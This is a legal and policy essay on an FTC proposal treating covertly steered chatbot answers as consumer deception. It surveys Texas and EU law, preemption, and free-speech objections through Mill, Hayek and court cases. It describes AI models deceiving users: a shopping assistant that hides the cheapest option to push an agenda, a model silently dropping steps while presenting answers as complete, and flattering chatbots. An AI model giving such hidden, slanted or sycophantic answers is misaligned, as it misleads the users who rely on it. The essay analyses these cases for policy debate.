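The promise in the first step comes partly from advertising. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports that the FTC cites Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, explains that the FTC also infers the promise from the nature of the product. People buy these systems to solve problems and get information, so selling one implies that it will try to do that.

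The supposed promise is only that companies will try to give correct answers, so a company breaks it by aiming at something else, not whenever its model is wrong. This is why the FTC can exempt hallucinations, the false statements that models make because of their technical limits, though a company may still deceive people by misstating how often they happen. It also explains why intention matters even though Section 5 doesn't require the FTC to prove that anyone meant to deceive.

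On the second step, according to a figure the FTC cites, users accept AI outputs without fact-checking them more than 90% of the time. But the FTC concedes, in a passage quoted by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, that users might expect a chatbot to balance "succinctness, clarity, relevance, accuracy and other objectives" rather than put accuracy above everything else. A short answer that omits a minor caveat is therefore not deceptive.

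The FTC's main example of the third step is a company that secretly trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions because it wants to correct what it regards as "historical injustices". Whether the company wants to advance an ideology, calm a public outcry or avoid being sued under a state law, the customer gets something other than what the company advertised. The FTC therefore needs to show that the company steered the model deliberately, but doesn't need to show that it had a bad motive.

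On the fourth step, Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, summarises the harm the FTC has in mind. Customers may pay for a service that doesn't work as advertised, or rely on answers made worse by the developer's hidden agenda.

A company can avoid all this by disclosing the steering. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the disclosure must be prominent and persistent enough to change what people expect. A line in the terms of service is not enough, nor is a single notice that later advertising contradicts. The notice must be more prominent the further the system departs from what people expect.

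### A chatbot that leaves out the chicken

Suppose a company sells a shopping assistant for $10 a month and advertises that it "always finds you the cheapest option". The founder wants people to eat less meat, so the company trains the model to leave meat out of its comparisons. A subscriber uploads her supermarket's price list and asks for the cheapest way to get 100 grams of protein a day. Chicken would cost her $1.20, but the assistant recommends tofu at $2.00 and doesn't mention chicken. If she follows the advice every day for a year, she spends an extra $292.

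The advertisement makes a false express claim, which satisfies the first part of the test. Her belief is reasonable because she asked a question with a definite answer and supplied the data. The claim is material because it affects what she buys for dinner and whether she subscribes. The FTC would only have to show that the claim was likely to mislead people like her, not that she personally was fooled. The media advocacy group Free Press (2026) agrees with the commission on this point. Proving that eating less meat is good for the planet wouldn't help the founder.

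If the assistant had misread the price list, there would be no steering, and the claim that it "always" finds the cheapest option would be an ordinary exaggeration about how well a product works. A subscriber could not tell such an error from deliberate steering, and the FTC would need the company's training records or a witness to do so.

Now suppose the company discloses what it is doing. A sentence on page 14 of the terms of service saying that recommendations "reflect our values" would not be enough to protect it. A label above every answer saying "This assistant does not recommend meat", together with an advertisement promising the cheapest *vegetarian* option, almost certainly would be. The model would still recommend the tofu, and the founder could still promote vegetarianism to anyone who wanted to subscribe.

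The case gets much harder if the subscriber asks whether it is wrong to eat meat and the assistant answers yes, as its makers intended. The FTC would have no price list to check that answer against. It would have to prove that the advertising led reasonable people to expect that the shopping assistant's makers had given it no view on the subject.

The same reasoning applies to decision outputs, but there the customer is usually a business. Suppose a vendor advertises a pilot-selection test as the most accurate available, then secretly adjusts the scores so that equal numbers pass from each group, even though some who pass will fail the training. On the FTC's theory, the vendor has deceived the airline that bought the test, because it designed the product, in words ZwillGen quotes from the draft, to "intentionally produce a worse output in service of another objective". But if the vendor stops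 its software from rewarding pushiness and so picks better candidates, the output isn't worse, and it's hard to see what the deception would be.

The FTC doesn't draw this distinction clearly. Consumer Finance Monitor advises lenders to consider whether their ordinary bias testing and adjustments could count as "suppressing accuracy". Arnold & Porter add that a company that fine-tunes another developer's model for its own customers might also be at risk, even though it has little control over what that developer did.

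### Intent in Texas and manipulation in Europe

Texas law also requires intent, but of a different kind. The state's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, passed in 2025 and in effect since 1 January 2026, forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. A disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that intent, so a claim like Derek Mobley's would fail under the act unless someone could show that Workday intended to exclude older applicants. The act separately bans systems built with the "sole intent" of impairing constitutional rights, which means that ban does not apply to a developer who had any other purpose.

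Only the Texas attorney general can enforce the act, and a company normally gets 60 days to fix a violation. After a complaint, the attorney general can demand a description of the system's purpose, the kind of data that went into it and its safeguards. This power suits an intent standard, because a company's records show its intentions more often than its outputs do.

The Texas act addresses what a developer intends to do to a group of people, while the FTC considers whether the developer has told customers its aim. An employer who announced that its hiring software was meant to reject women would not be deceiving anyone, but the announcement would give the attorney general proof of the intent that the Texas act prohibits. The vegetarian shopping assistant doesn't violate the Texas act, because it neither discriminates against a protected class nor encourages anyone to commit a crime or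 harm themselves.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique seriously weakens someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

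Because an effect is enough, a European regulator doesn't have to prove that the company intended to change anyone's behaviour. Unlike the FTC, though, it does have to prove that significant harm occurred or was reasonably likely. An extra $292 a year for tofu probably falls short of that standard, but a chatbot that secretly steered patients away from their heart medication would meet it. Most political slant would be very hard to bring under Article 5, because the regulator would have to show that a slanted answer had changed someone's decision in a way that caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to. Europe's closer equivalent to Section 5 is an older law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which bans misleading claims and omissions likely to change what an average consumer buys.

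### Have AI companies made this promise?

Most lawyers who object to the FTC's draft accept that Section 5 applies to AI companies. In 2025 the commission finished a case against IntelliVision, which had advertised its face recognition software as free of racial and gender bias without the evidence to support it. That claim was specific and testers could check it, but the new theory depends on a promise that most companies haven't made explicitly.

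Bilal Sayyed, who ran the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, supports some of the draft, including its treatment of motive and of buried disclaimers. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) objects that the commission has combined several companies' slogans into one promise for a whole industry. Much of what it cites, such as "Like an expert in your pocket", is what lawyers call puffery, praise so vague that nobody takes it literally. When an implied claim isn't clear from the advertisement, the FTC's own 1983 policy requires outside evidence of how people understand it. For example, a federal appeals court accepted consumer surveys in a dispute over what buyers took "biodegradable" plastic to mean.

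The FTC cites no such survey about AI. Sayyed points out that the 90% figure can't substitute for one, because it shows that people rely on the answers, not what they believe about how the company trained the model. People might accept an answer without checking it and still assume that the company had balanced accuracy against safety and tone.

This defect is serious but easy to repair. The FTC could show several hundred people a chatbot's home page and ask what they would expect it to do if the facts embarrassed one political party. Sayyed also suggests that the agency use Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it make companies answer questions. It did that in September 2025, when it ordered seven chatbot companies to report on child safety, so it could presumably ask similar companies what they instruct their models to do. It needs no survey when a company's advertisement makes the promise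 expressly, like the one for the shopping assistant.

The International Center for Law & Economics concludes that reasonable consumers have little basis for expecting perfect accuracy or complete neutrality from AI products, and that the FTC may have no viable case. AI companies repeatedly tell users that their products make mistakes. OpenAI states that accuracy "will never reach 100%", Anthropic tells users not to rely on outputs without checking them, and even xAI's terms for Grok, the "truth-seeking" chatbot, warn against relying on its outputs as truth.

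But warning users that an AI makes mistakes doesn't tell them that its developer deliberately steers its answers. Similarly, a manufacturer that admits its bathroom scales may be off by a pound hasn't told buyers that it set them to read three pounds light. Under the FTC's theory, companies promise only to strive for accuracy, so disclaimers of perfection don't contradict it. ICLE has a stronger argument about neutrality, which few of the cited slogans mention.

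There is also very little evidence that the problem exists. According to Sayyed, the claim that companies secretly train models to distort facts rests on one Fox News story about an Anthropic employee's remarks. Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns*, complains that the draft doesn't identify "a single false advertisement or deceived consumer". Secret steering is hard to discover, so a lack of known victims doesn't prove much. But the FTC requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for their claims, and Sayyed's request that it meet a similar standard is fair.

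### Which hidden aims count?

Nearly all the FTC's examples concern steering to the left, such as pursuing "equity" or avoiding disparate impact. A footnote exempts refusals to produce content that the Constitution doesn't protect, as well as limits that developers impose for cybersecurity. Sayyed argues that a user who runs into an undisclosed safety rule has been diverted from her goal, just like one who gets a politically adjusted answer. He wants the same test for both, which is whether people had a demonstrable expectation and the company departed from it in a way that mattered to them. The imbalance also invites a free-speech challenge.

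One possible reply is that a refusal is visible. A user who asks for help with malware and gets turned down knows something has overridden her request, and can look elsewhere. But this reply doesn't cover a model that quietly leaves out a dangerous step and presents the rest as complete. It also gives no reason to treat a hidden left-wing aim differently from a hidden right-wing or commercial one.

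The FTC admits in another footnote that the exact line between bias and its absence "may be difficult to draw". ZwillGen's lawyers showed the difficulty by asking three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century. All three put Franklin Roosevelt first, but only two included Henry Ford and only one included Albert Einstein. None of the lists was wrong, so there was no "best" answer for a developer to depart from. ZwillGen also raises the case of a developer who trains a model to stop flattering its users. Many users like flattery, so it is unclear whether the developer has overridden their objectives or served them.

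Sayyed would confine the theory to things that someone can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint, consulted the sources it named or avoided certain data. The theory would then cover the missing chicken but not the question of whether eating meat is wrong. It would also exclude most complaints about political slant, including Andrew Bailey's about the ranking of presidents. The FTC could still act in some political cases. If a company advertised that it never instructs its model to favour a party, but did so in the system prompt, the FTC could use the prompt to prove the lie without deciding which answers were balanced.

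Some of the proposal's supporters want it to go further. In *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a foreign-policy think tank, asks the FTC to cover propaganda from foreign governments. FDD found that American models rely too heavily on state-aligned media when they answer questions about international conflicts. State outlets publish a lot, charge nothing and share their stories widely, so AI systems find them easily. Some governments now write material specifically to influence AI models.

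This bias complicates the division between chosen and unchosen biases, because a foreign government chose it but the developer may not know about it. FDD wants companies to keep records of their major data sources and to label answers that lean heavily on hostile governments' media. A company could do that only if it first looked for the influence, so FDD's proposal is closer to the duties that civil rights groups want for hiring software.

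### Can the FTC override state laws?

The fifth step of the FTC's argument, the one the president ordered, is the weakest. The commission declares that a state law requiring a company to deceive its customers "obviously conflicts" with Section 5. That is true, but neither ICLE nor Sayyed can find a state law that requires such deception.

Federal law can override a state law by implication if nobody can obey both. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), state law required makers of generic drugs to put stronger warnings on their labels, while federal law forbade them to change the labels on their own. The Supreme Court held that the federal rule prevailed. AI companies face no such conflict, because a vendor that adjusts its hiring scores to comply with a state law can tell its customers, and the FTC itself accepts that adequate disclosure prevents deception. A conflict would arise only if a state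 required the adjustment and also forbade the company to disclose it.

Colorado's 2026 act is a particularly poor example, because it dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The FTC says that the new version "poses many of the same concerns", since developers may still be liable when their customers discriminate. It predicts that some developers will suppress accuracy to avoid that liability and then hide what they have done. Even if the act gives some of them a reason to deceive people, it does not require them to.

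Federal law can also override a state law that stands in the way of what Congress wanted. Arnold & Porter think the FTC might argue that state laws do this by pushing developers into changes that are difficult to disclose fully. Sayyed answers that the burden of making a disclosure isn't a conflict. ICLE adds that Congress has let state consumer laws operate alongside the FTC Act for decades. The precedent the FTC cites, *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline*, was about natural gas, which Congress had placed under a comprehensive federal scheme.

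Courts are unlikely to defer to the commission on this. Since *Loper Bright* (2024) they have interpreted statutes for themselves, and they give little weight to views on preemption that an agency hasn't put through formal rulemaking. Sayyed recommends that the FTC replace the whole discussion with a more modest statement that obeying a state law is no defence for a company that deceives its customers. A vendor that adjusted its scores because of Colorado's law would then have to say so in its sales material, and the law would remain in force.

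## The free-speech and classical-liberal case against regulating outputs

Classical liberals and free-speech groups object to letting a government agency decide what a fair answer from a chatbot would be. If the FTC can punish a developer for steering a chatbot to the left, a later FTC can punish one for steering it to the right, and both would be judging political speech. Most of these critics don't claim that chatbots are fair, but they would rather let critics and competitors respond to a slanted one. Their case rests partly on philosophy, which would apply in any country, and partly on the First Amendment, which bars American governments from abridging the freedom of speech.

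### Mill on tolerating error

John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of tolerating error in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), and ICLE draws on his four grounds in its comment to the FTC. A suppressed opinion may be true. If it is false, it may still contain part of the truth, which emerges only when the opinion collides with the prevailing view. Even if the prevailing view is wholly true, people who never hear it challenged won't understand the reasons for it, and in time they will repeat it as dogma that has no real effect on how they think.

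Mill's first ground, that a silenced opinion may be true, applies to chatbots. In February 2021 Facebook began removing posts claiming that covid was man-made, and in May it stopped, because the origin of the virus was still an open question. An agency that had ordered every chatbot to deny a laboratory origin that spring would have imposed the same mistake on everyone. But Facebook is a private company, so the example also shows that developers can make this mistake themselves. Mill feared the pressure of private opinion as well as the law, so his argument also counts against a company that trains an unpopular opinion out of its model, though it doesn't follow that the state should put the opinion back.

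The second ground requires a collision between opinions, which may not happen in a private chat. Both sides in the Missouri dispute could cite facts about Donald Trump and antisemitism, such as the embassy move and the dinner with Nick Fuentes. If a newspaper left out either fact, its rivals would soon point out the omission. If a chatbot does, the user may be the only person who sees the answer, and may not know that anything is missing.

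Chatbots could serve Mill's third ground better than newspapers do, because a user can ask for the best case against whatever she believes. But Mill thought people should hear opposing arguments from those who actually believe them, and a chatbot will argue for a flat tax and then against it with equal fluency. On the fourth ground, a government that approved answers would certainly encourage dogma, but developers who train their models on much the same text and hire raters with much the same assumptions may produce uniform answers without any censor.

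Mill also separated opinion from trade. He held that anyone who sells goods to the public affects other people's interests, and he accepted public controls on adulterated goods and compulsory labels on poisons. He would probably have let the FTC pursue the company whose shopping assistant promised to find the cheapest protein but hid the chicken. He is much less likely to have let it pursue a company over its chatbot's opinion on eating meat.

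### Hayek on who knows enough to judge

Friedrich Hayek's argument is about what regulators can't know. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), he argued that a central planner can't run an economy well because the necessary knowledge is spread among many people, each of whom knows a little, often about local and passing circumstances. In his example, if a source of tin disappears or somebody finds a new use for the metal, the price rises and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why. No official would know enough to tell each of them how much to cut back.

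A regulator of chatbots would have a similar problem. The FTC's draft assumes that companies promise the best possible output, but the best output depends on who is asking. A nurse and a crime novelist may both ask how much paracetamol is dangerous but need different answers. The FTC can't know how each user wants a chatbot to balance accuracy against brevity, but a user who dislikes the balance can say so in her next message or cancel her subscription.

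However, Hayek relied on prices to carry information. A tin shortage raises the price a manufacturer pays, even if he knows nothing about mines. But a chatbot subscriber pays the same $20 a month for false answers as for true ones, and if she never finds out that an answer was false, the company can't learn about the error from her. Also, not all knowledge is dispersed; one official with a reference book can check which countries signed the Abraham Accords.

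The argument also applies to developers, because a company that writes one set of rules for how its model discusses abortion with hundreds of millions of people is a kind of central planner. A follower of Hayek can reply that no developer needs to be wise as long as its customers can switch to another, but then the argument depends on how well competition works. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek wrote that competition requires laws against fraud and deception, so the argument also leaves room for those laws.

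### Training as editing

The constitutional argument draws on cases that protect editorial choices. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had attacked. In *Hurley* (1995), it let the organisers of a Boston parade exclude a gay and lesbian group, because choosing who marches is a form of expression. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could remove or demote posts. Texas wanted to correct feeds that it thought were skewed against conservatives, and the Court said that it is not the government's job to "un-bias" private expression.

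In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) extends this reasoning to language models. A company chooses what its model is trained on, which answers to reward and what the model should refuse, and he regards all of these choices as editorial. At a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy panel (2026), he added smaller choices, such as whether a chatbot has a sense of humour and how firmly it contradicts a user who is wrong. Fentonmiller argues that the FTC uses "steering" to describe what the Supreme Court calls editing.

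*Moody* doesn't settle the matter. As Barthold acknowledges, the Court sent the cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the two laws covered, so it didn't strictly need to discuss feeds. The majority also expressly set aside feeds that only give users what they seem to want, without applying any content standards of the company's own. Social media companies choose among other people's posts, whereas a chatbot generates text that nobody at the company has read. Megan Iorio of EPIC told the panel that some of what developers do is expressive and a lot of it isn't, which seems right. For example, developers express a view when they train a model to condemn racism, but not when they choose how many processors to train it on.

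Two other cases involve products more like chatbots. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court gave full First Amendment protection to video games, whose content changes with what the player does. In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), a federal court in New York ruled for a Chinese search engine that had allegedly hidden pro-democracy material. The court reasoned that selecting and ranking results involves editorial judgement. Free-speech groups now cite *Zhang* against government control of AI, though the ruling protected a company's freedom to censor.

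### Lies, readers and viewpoints

Americans have some right to say false things, which counts against an objection the FTC could make: even if training is editing, nobody has a right to edit answers until they are false. Xavier Alvarez told a public meeting that he had received the Congressional Medal of Honor, a lie that a federal statute made a crime. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down the statute by six votes to three. Four of the six justices rejected any general exception to the First Amendment for false statements. They applied strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a restriction is necessary to achieve a compelling interest, and thought that the public could answer the lie with the truth. The other two reached the same result under a more lenient test.

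ICLE infers that the FTC couldn't treat a chatbot's inaccurate answer as an injury in itself. That is probably right, but *Alvarez* doesn't protect a company that lies to its customers. The four justices left governments free to punish lies that people tell to get money, and in 2013 Congress passed a narrower law against lying about medals to get money or another tangible benefit. An AI company that misdescribes its product to sell subscriptions is more like the people covered by the 2013 law than like Alvarez.

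Readers and listeners have First Amendment rights of their own. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court considered a law that let the Post Office hold back foreign communist propaganda until the addressee sent in a card asking for it. The Court ruled that making Corliss Lamont ask the government for his copy of the *Peking Review* violated his rights, whatever rights the Chinese publisher had. Barthold told the panel that people who want to read Aristotle have First Amendment rights even if Aristotle has none. So a user could object to government censorship of a chatbot even if neither the chatbot nor its developer counted as a speaker. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, agreed that robots have no First Amendment rights and put users' rights first.

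This argument works better for someone who wants a Marxist chatbot than for someone who has one without knowing it, because Lamont knew what he had ordered. A user who asks for a neutral summary and gets a secretly slanted one could say that the FTC is helping her get the information she wanted. Barthold would have to answer that her constitutional right protects her only from the government, so it doesn't entitle her to an honest chatbot. But that right also doesn't prevent a consumer law from requiring one.

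The FTC's legal position is weakest when it singles out particular opinions. Courts are suspicious of rules that depend on what a speaker says, and they almost never uphold rules that depend on which side the speaker takes. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation point out that the draft's examples disfavour one side of a political debate, and that the president who ordered the draft had already listed the ideas he objected to. The groups add that a future commission could use the same authority against a model's answers on climate science or vaccine safety, which they would also oppose.

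It would help if the FTC removed the partisan examples and added others about hidden right-wing and commercial aims. But the groups argue that even an impartial accuracy standard is unconstitutional, because officials have to read what a model wrote before they can apply it. That argument would also rule out action against false advertising, since officials have to read an advertisement before they can call it false. Yet the groups themselves support the FTC's case against a company that exaggerated the accuracy of its tool for detecting AI-written text. The important distinction is between checking a company's claim about its product and judging the opinions that the product expresses.

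Making its statement non-binding would not protect the FTC either. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent distributors lists of books it considered unfit for young people. The commission couldn't ban books, but it reminded the distributors that it could recommend prosecution, and police visited them. The Supreme Court treated this as censorship. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects AI companies to respond to the FTC much as the distributors did, by aligning their policies with the views of whichever administration is in power. In its 2026 comment, Cato notes that the FTC had already warned Apple News in February that its selection of stories might deceive users.

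### The newspaper analogy

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation ask the FTC to imagine the same policy applied to newspapers. In their example, an agency announces that newspapers have promised, at least implicitly, to try to report the truth, and that readers rely on this promise. Any newspaper that secretly puts an ideology ahead of accuracy must therefore change its editing or print a prominent warning that satisfies the agency. The groups think nobody would regard this as simple consumer protection.

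The FTC has faced similar cases and stayed out of them. In 1922 the *Encyclopedia Americana* promised "accuracy", "fairness" and freedom from political or religious prejudice "of any kind". Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) observe in *Comments of TechFreedom* that the FTC has often sued encyclopedia publishers over how they sold their books but has never policed the objectivity of the articles. In 2004 the campaign group MoveOn asked the FTC to investigate Fox News's slogan, "Fair and Balanced". The FTC's chairman, Timothy Muris, declined because he saw no way to evaluate the slogan without evaluating the news.

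The analogy to newspapers is imperfect. Newspaper readers know that there is an editor, and many could name the paper's politics, whereas the FTC is worried about people who take a chatbot for a neutral tool. Everyone who buys a newspaper gets the same front page, so a rival can check it, while a chatbot can give a million people different answers in private. These differences make a hidden slant more effective and harder to catch, but they don't help the FTC decide what a balanced answer would be.

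Even with publishers, the law distinguishes between a book and the advertisement for it. In 1967 the FTC ruled against Rodale Press for advertising that its health encyclopedia had the answer to any health problem. More recently, in *FTC v. Agora Financial*, a court declined to judge most of the medical advice in a book about diabetes but found two misrepresentations in the advertising. Szóka and colleagues conclude that the FTC can't police claims of objectivity without policing objectivity. That is true of a slogan like "Fair and Balanced", but the FTC can check a claim like "always finds you the cheapest option" against a price list.

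Szóka and colleagues also accept that a chatbot may deceive people if it recommends products because of a hidden financial interest. They don't extend this to a chatbot that secretly promotes a cause, though its users also get worse advice. They argue that speech is commercial only if the speaker has an economic motive, and that the FTC has no power over speech that isn't commercial. But a company that slants its chatbot out of conviction still advertises the chatbot to make money, so this argument protects the slanted answers better than it protects a false advertisement for them.

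The three groups' objection to the remedy is more convincing. A company that makes a false claim can normally comply with the law by dropping the claim. But the FTC infers part of the promise from the sale of an AI system alone, and a company can't drop a promise it never stated. It has to change what its model writes or attach a warning, and in either case the government has altered the speech itself.

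### Whether anyone is speaking

Every argument above except the one about readers depends on a chatbot's answers being somebody's speech. The first prominent ruling on that question came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A Florida teenager killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*, and his mother sued the company that ran it. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. She refused, writing that the company had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

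According to the Free Speech Center, Conway was "not prepared" to call the chatbot's output speech "at this stage", and she found that the company could assert its users' right to receive the output. Courthouse News overstated the decision by reporting it as a ruling that language models are not speech. *The Listener’s First Amendment* describes how she then let the mother's claims about defective design and missing warnings go ahead, treating the chatbot as a product for that purpose without deciding that it is one. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, argued in a brief that she had broken with a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeal court ruled on the question.

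Conway relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurring opinion in *Moody*. Barrett had imagined a platform that uses a language model to decide which posts are hateful, and asked whether a human being has then made an expressive choice. Barthold complains that judges have treated her question as an answer, and cites two more 2025 rulings about social media, from a federal appeals court and a North Carolina court. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) reports that a federal court in San Jose held in August 2026 that the First Amendment protects platforms when they block speech but not when they recommend it. If courts applied that distinction to chatbots, a refusal might get more protection than an answer.

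Legal scholars have developed the doubt further. Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, argues that when a system such as ChatGPT produces text, no one is communicating. According to an essay in Lawfare, he rules out the model, the developer and the user in turn as the speaker. The essay also describes a similar argument by Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy, who say that machine output lacks "speech certainty" because no human speaker knows the content of the output as the model produces it. In another, David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison say that the models have no intention to communicate. A second Lawfare essay cites Dan Burk, who compares AI text to patterns in the clouds, in which people can find a meaning that nobody put there.

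Barthold replies that Jackson Pollock didn't know where each drop of paint would land, and that no librarian knows every opinion on the shelves. The organisers in *Hurley* let almost anyone march and didn't control what each group expressed, yet the parade still counted as their expression. These examples are a good answer to the objection that speakers must know exactly what they will express. They are less persuasive about intention, because Pollock meant to make his paintings, while a developer may never have thought about the question a user asks.

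Salib's argument therefore depends on where the bias came from. If a chatbot tells jokes about smelly Sicilians because such jokes were in its training text, it's hard to name anyone who was expressing that view. But an executive who has the system prompt changed so that the model favours wealth taxes expresses a view, just as a newspaper owner does by telling the leader writers to support a candidate. The constitutional defence is therefore stronger for deliberate steering, which the FTC wants to restrain, than for unintended bias, which it would leave alone. A developer that defends its chatbot's slant in court as editorial opinion will also find it harder to tell customers that the chatbot has no slant.

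Salib argues that a safety law that keeps models from helping terrorists make biological weapons has to limit what the models write. His opponents worry about what else a government could do if outputs had no protection. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that the government could then make chatbots recognise only two genders. This danger is a good reason to take readers' rights seriously, as Conway did, though it doesn't show that anybody is speaking. Even under her ruling, the government would have to justify any infringement of users' rights before it could dictate a chatbot's politics.

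Courts are still deciding whether the First Amendment protects AI outputs. In October 2026, the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University argued that it can't shield OpenAI from her claim that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

### Whether customers can correct a slanted chatbot

ICLE expects competition to correct slanted chatbots without government intervention. Companies that keep giving bad answers should lose customers to those that give better ones. ICLE points to Google, which quickly changed its Gemini image generator in 2024 after the public objected to its ideologically slanted pictures. Purnell and Thierer (2026), in *Comments of the R Street Institute*, compare chatbots to video games, whose players learn about a game's politics from reviewers before they buy. They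 note that reviewers also cover AI, and cite *The Washington Post*'s June 2026 test of popular chatbots for political bias.

Gemini's pictures were an easy case because anyone could see what was wrong with them, but a user who never learns about the missing chicken has no reason to cancel. Markets also reward companies for pleasing their customers, which isn't the same as telling them the truth. Cato's comment gives the example of OpenAI, which revised an overly flattering version of ChatGPT because it believed customers found the flattery unsettling and the chatbot less trustworthy. Another company with the same customers might decide that flattery sells.

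Competition also helps less if all the competitors are wrong in the same way. Suppose three chatbots each give a wrong answer to 10% of factual questions. If their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong on about one question in a thousand, and a user who compares them will catch nearly every mistake. If they all learned the same errors from the same websites, all three could be wrong on as many as one question in ten. In the Missouri ranking, ChatGPT and the chatbots from Meta and Google all placed Trump last, so a user who disliked ChatGPT's placement would have found the same one at the other two.

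Users still have a real choice of chatbots. The six providers whose terms ICLE quotes include xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and Gab AI, which differ from one another at least as much as most newspapers do. But training a leading model is expensive, and a few companies could come to dominate. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation call concentration in the industry "a genuine concern" and want the FTC to address it through competition law. That could keep several companies in business, but it couldn't make them offer different views.

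Even if one company had a monopoly on chatbots, the government wouldn't automatically be allowed to rebalance their answers. In *Tornillo*, the Supreme Court struck down a right of reply even though its supporters argued that a few owners controlled the newspapers. The Court had allowed more regulation of broadcasting in *Red Lion* (1969), where it upheld a duty to give balanced coverage because the airwaves had room for only a limited number of stations, but the number of chatbots has no comparable limit.

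Markets almost completely fail to correct bias in decision outputs, because applicants don't choose the software that scores them. An employer that loses good candidates has some reason to complain to the vendor, but it will rarely learn how good the rejected candidates were.

### When the government is the customer

Most of these objections don't apply when the government buys a chatbot for its own staff. A city can decide which monuments to put in its own park, as the Supreme Court held in *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009), and an agency can likewise decide what kind of chatbot drafts its letters. Barthold therefore thinks the 2025 order against "woke AI" in federal purchasing "just might be constitutional", and the three groups say it may well be. But Barthold asks readers to imagine a president applying the same order to every model in the country and requiring the models to agree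 that the 2020 election was stolen.

The government's power as a buyer also has limits. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could decide which AIDS programmes to fund but couldn't make the organisations that ran them adopt a policy opposing prostitution. By the same reasoning, an agency can insist on a neutral chatbot for its own offices, but it probably can't refuse to buy from a company because that company sells a left-wing chatbot to the public.

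The distinction could also fail in practice. Purnell and Thierer argue that companies generally can't build fifty versions of a model for fifty states. If so, they may not want to build a separate one for the federal government either, in which case the government's preferences as a customer would affect what everyone else reads. But a company can cheaply give federal users a different system prompt, so this is a serious worry only if an agency demands changes to the training.

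### Where the opponents disagree

Opponents of the FTC's proposal agree on little beyond their opposition to it. Purnell and Thierer want Congress to set national rules. They cite a count of more than 1,800 pending AI bills, most of them in the states, and fear that companies will have to design every product for the strictest large state. They would let states enforce general laws against fraud, but they reject deception claims based on a model's ideological design. ICLE also prefers a national framework, though it doubts that the FTC can create one alone. It accepts deception cases where a company's marketing makes a concrete false claim.

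This preference for one national policy over separate state laws seems at odds with Hayek, who might have expected fifty legislatures to discover more than one would. Purnell and Thierer's reply is fair for chatbots, because California's rule could in effect apply nationwide. It is less convincing for decision outputs, because New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023 without forcing the rest of the country to do the same.

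Civil-liberties groups want to protect chatbots from the FTC and keep the state laws. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation argue that only Congress could displace those laws, and the ACLU also opposes displacing them. Free Press calls disparate impact a key tool for finding and correcting algorithmic bias, and in the same comment calls the FTC's plan an unconstitutional attempt to police ideological speech. These positions are consistent if hiring decisions are conduct and chatbot answers are speech, as the ACLU argues.

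Cato rejects both kinds of regulation. It argues in its comment that Colorado's law prohibits certain AI outputs even if the Constitution protects them, and so interferes with AI companies' editorial choices just as the FTC would. Cato is writing about the 2026 act, but its complaint about a "disparate impact" standard fits the repealed 2024 act better. It also makes no separate argument for software that scores job applicants, where the claim that companies are making editorial choices is weakest. The FTC similarly argues, in a footnote that ICLE quotes, that a state can't restrict truthful speech merely because someone might use it to discriminate.

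The Cato Institute also defends chatbots that take sides. In early 2025 Vice President JD Vance promised that the administration would ensure that American AI was "free from ideological bias". Cato replied in an essay that all models are biased in some way, and that people have a right to build biased ones on purpose. Its examples include an AI Jesus that talked to parishioners in Lucerne and a Karl Marx chatbot on Character.AI. Cato counts even a chatbot's condemnation of genocide as an ideological choice, though a widely accepted one. Mill might have approved of the Marx chatbot, because he thought people should hear arguments from those who believe them, and it comes closer to that than a neutral assistant does.

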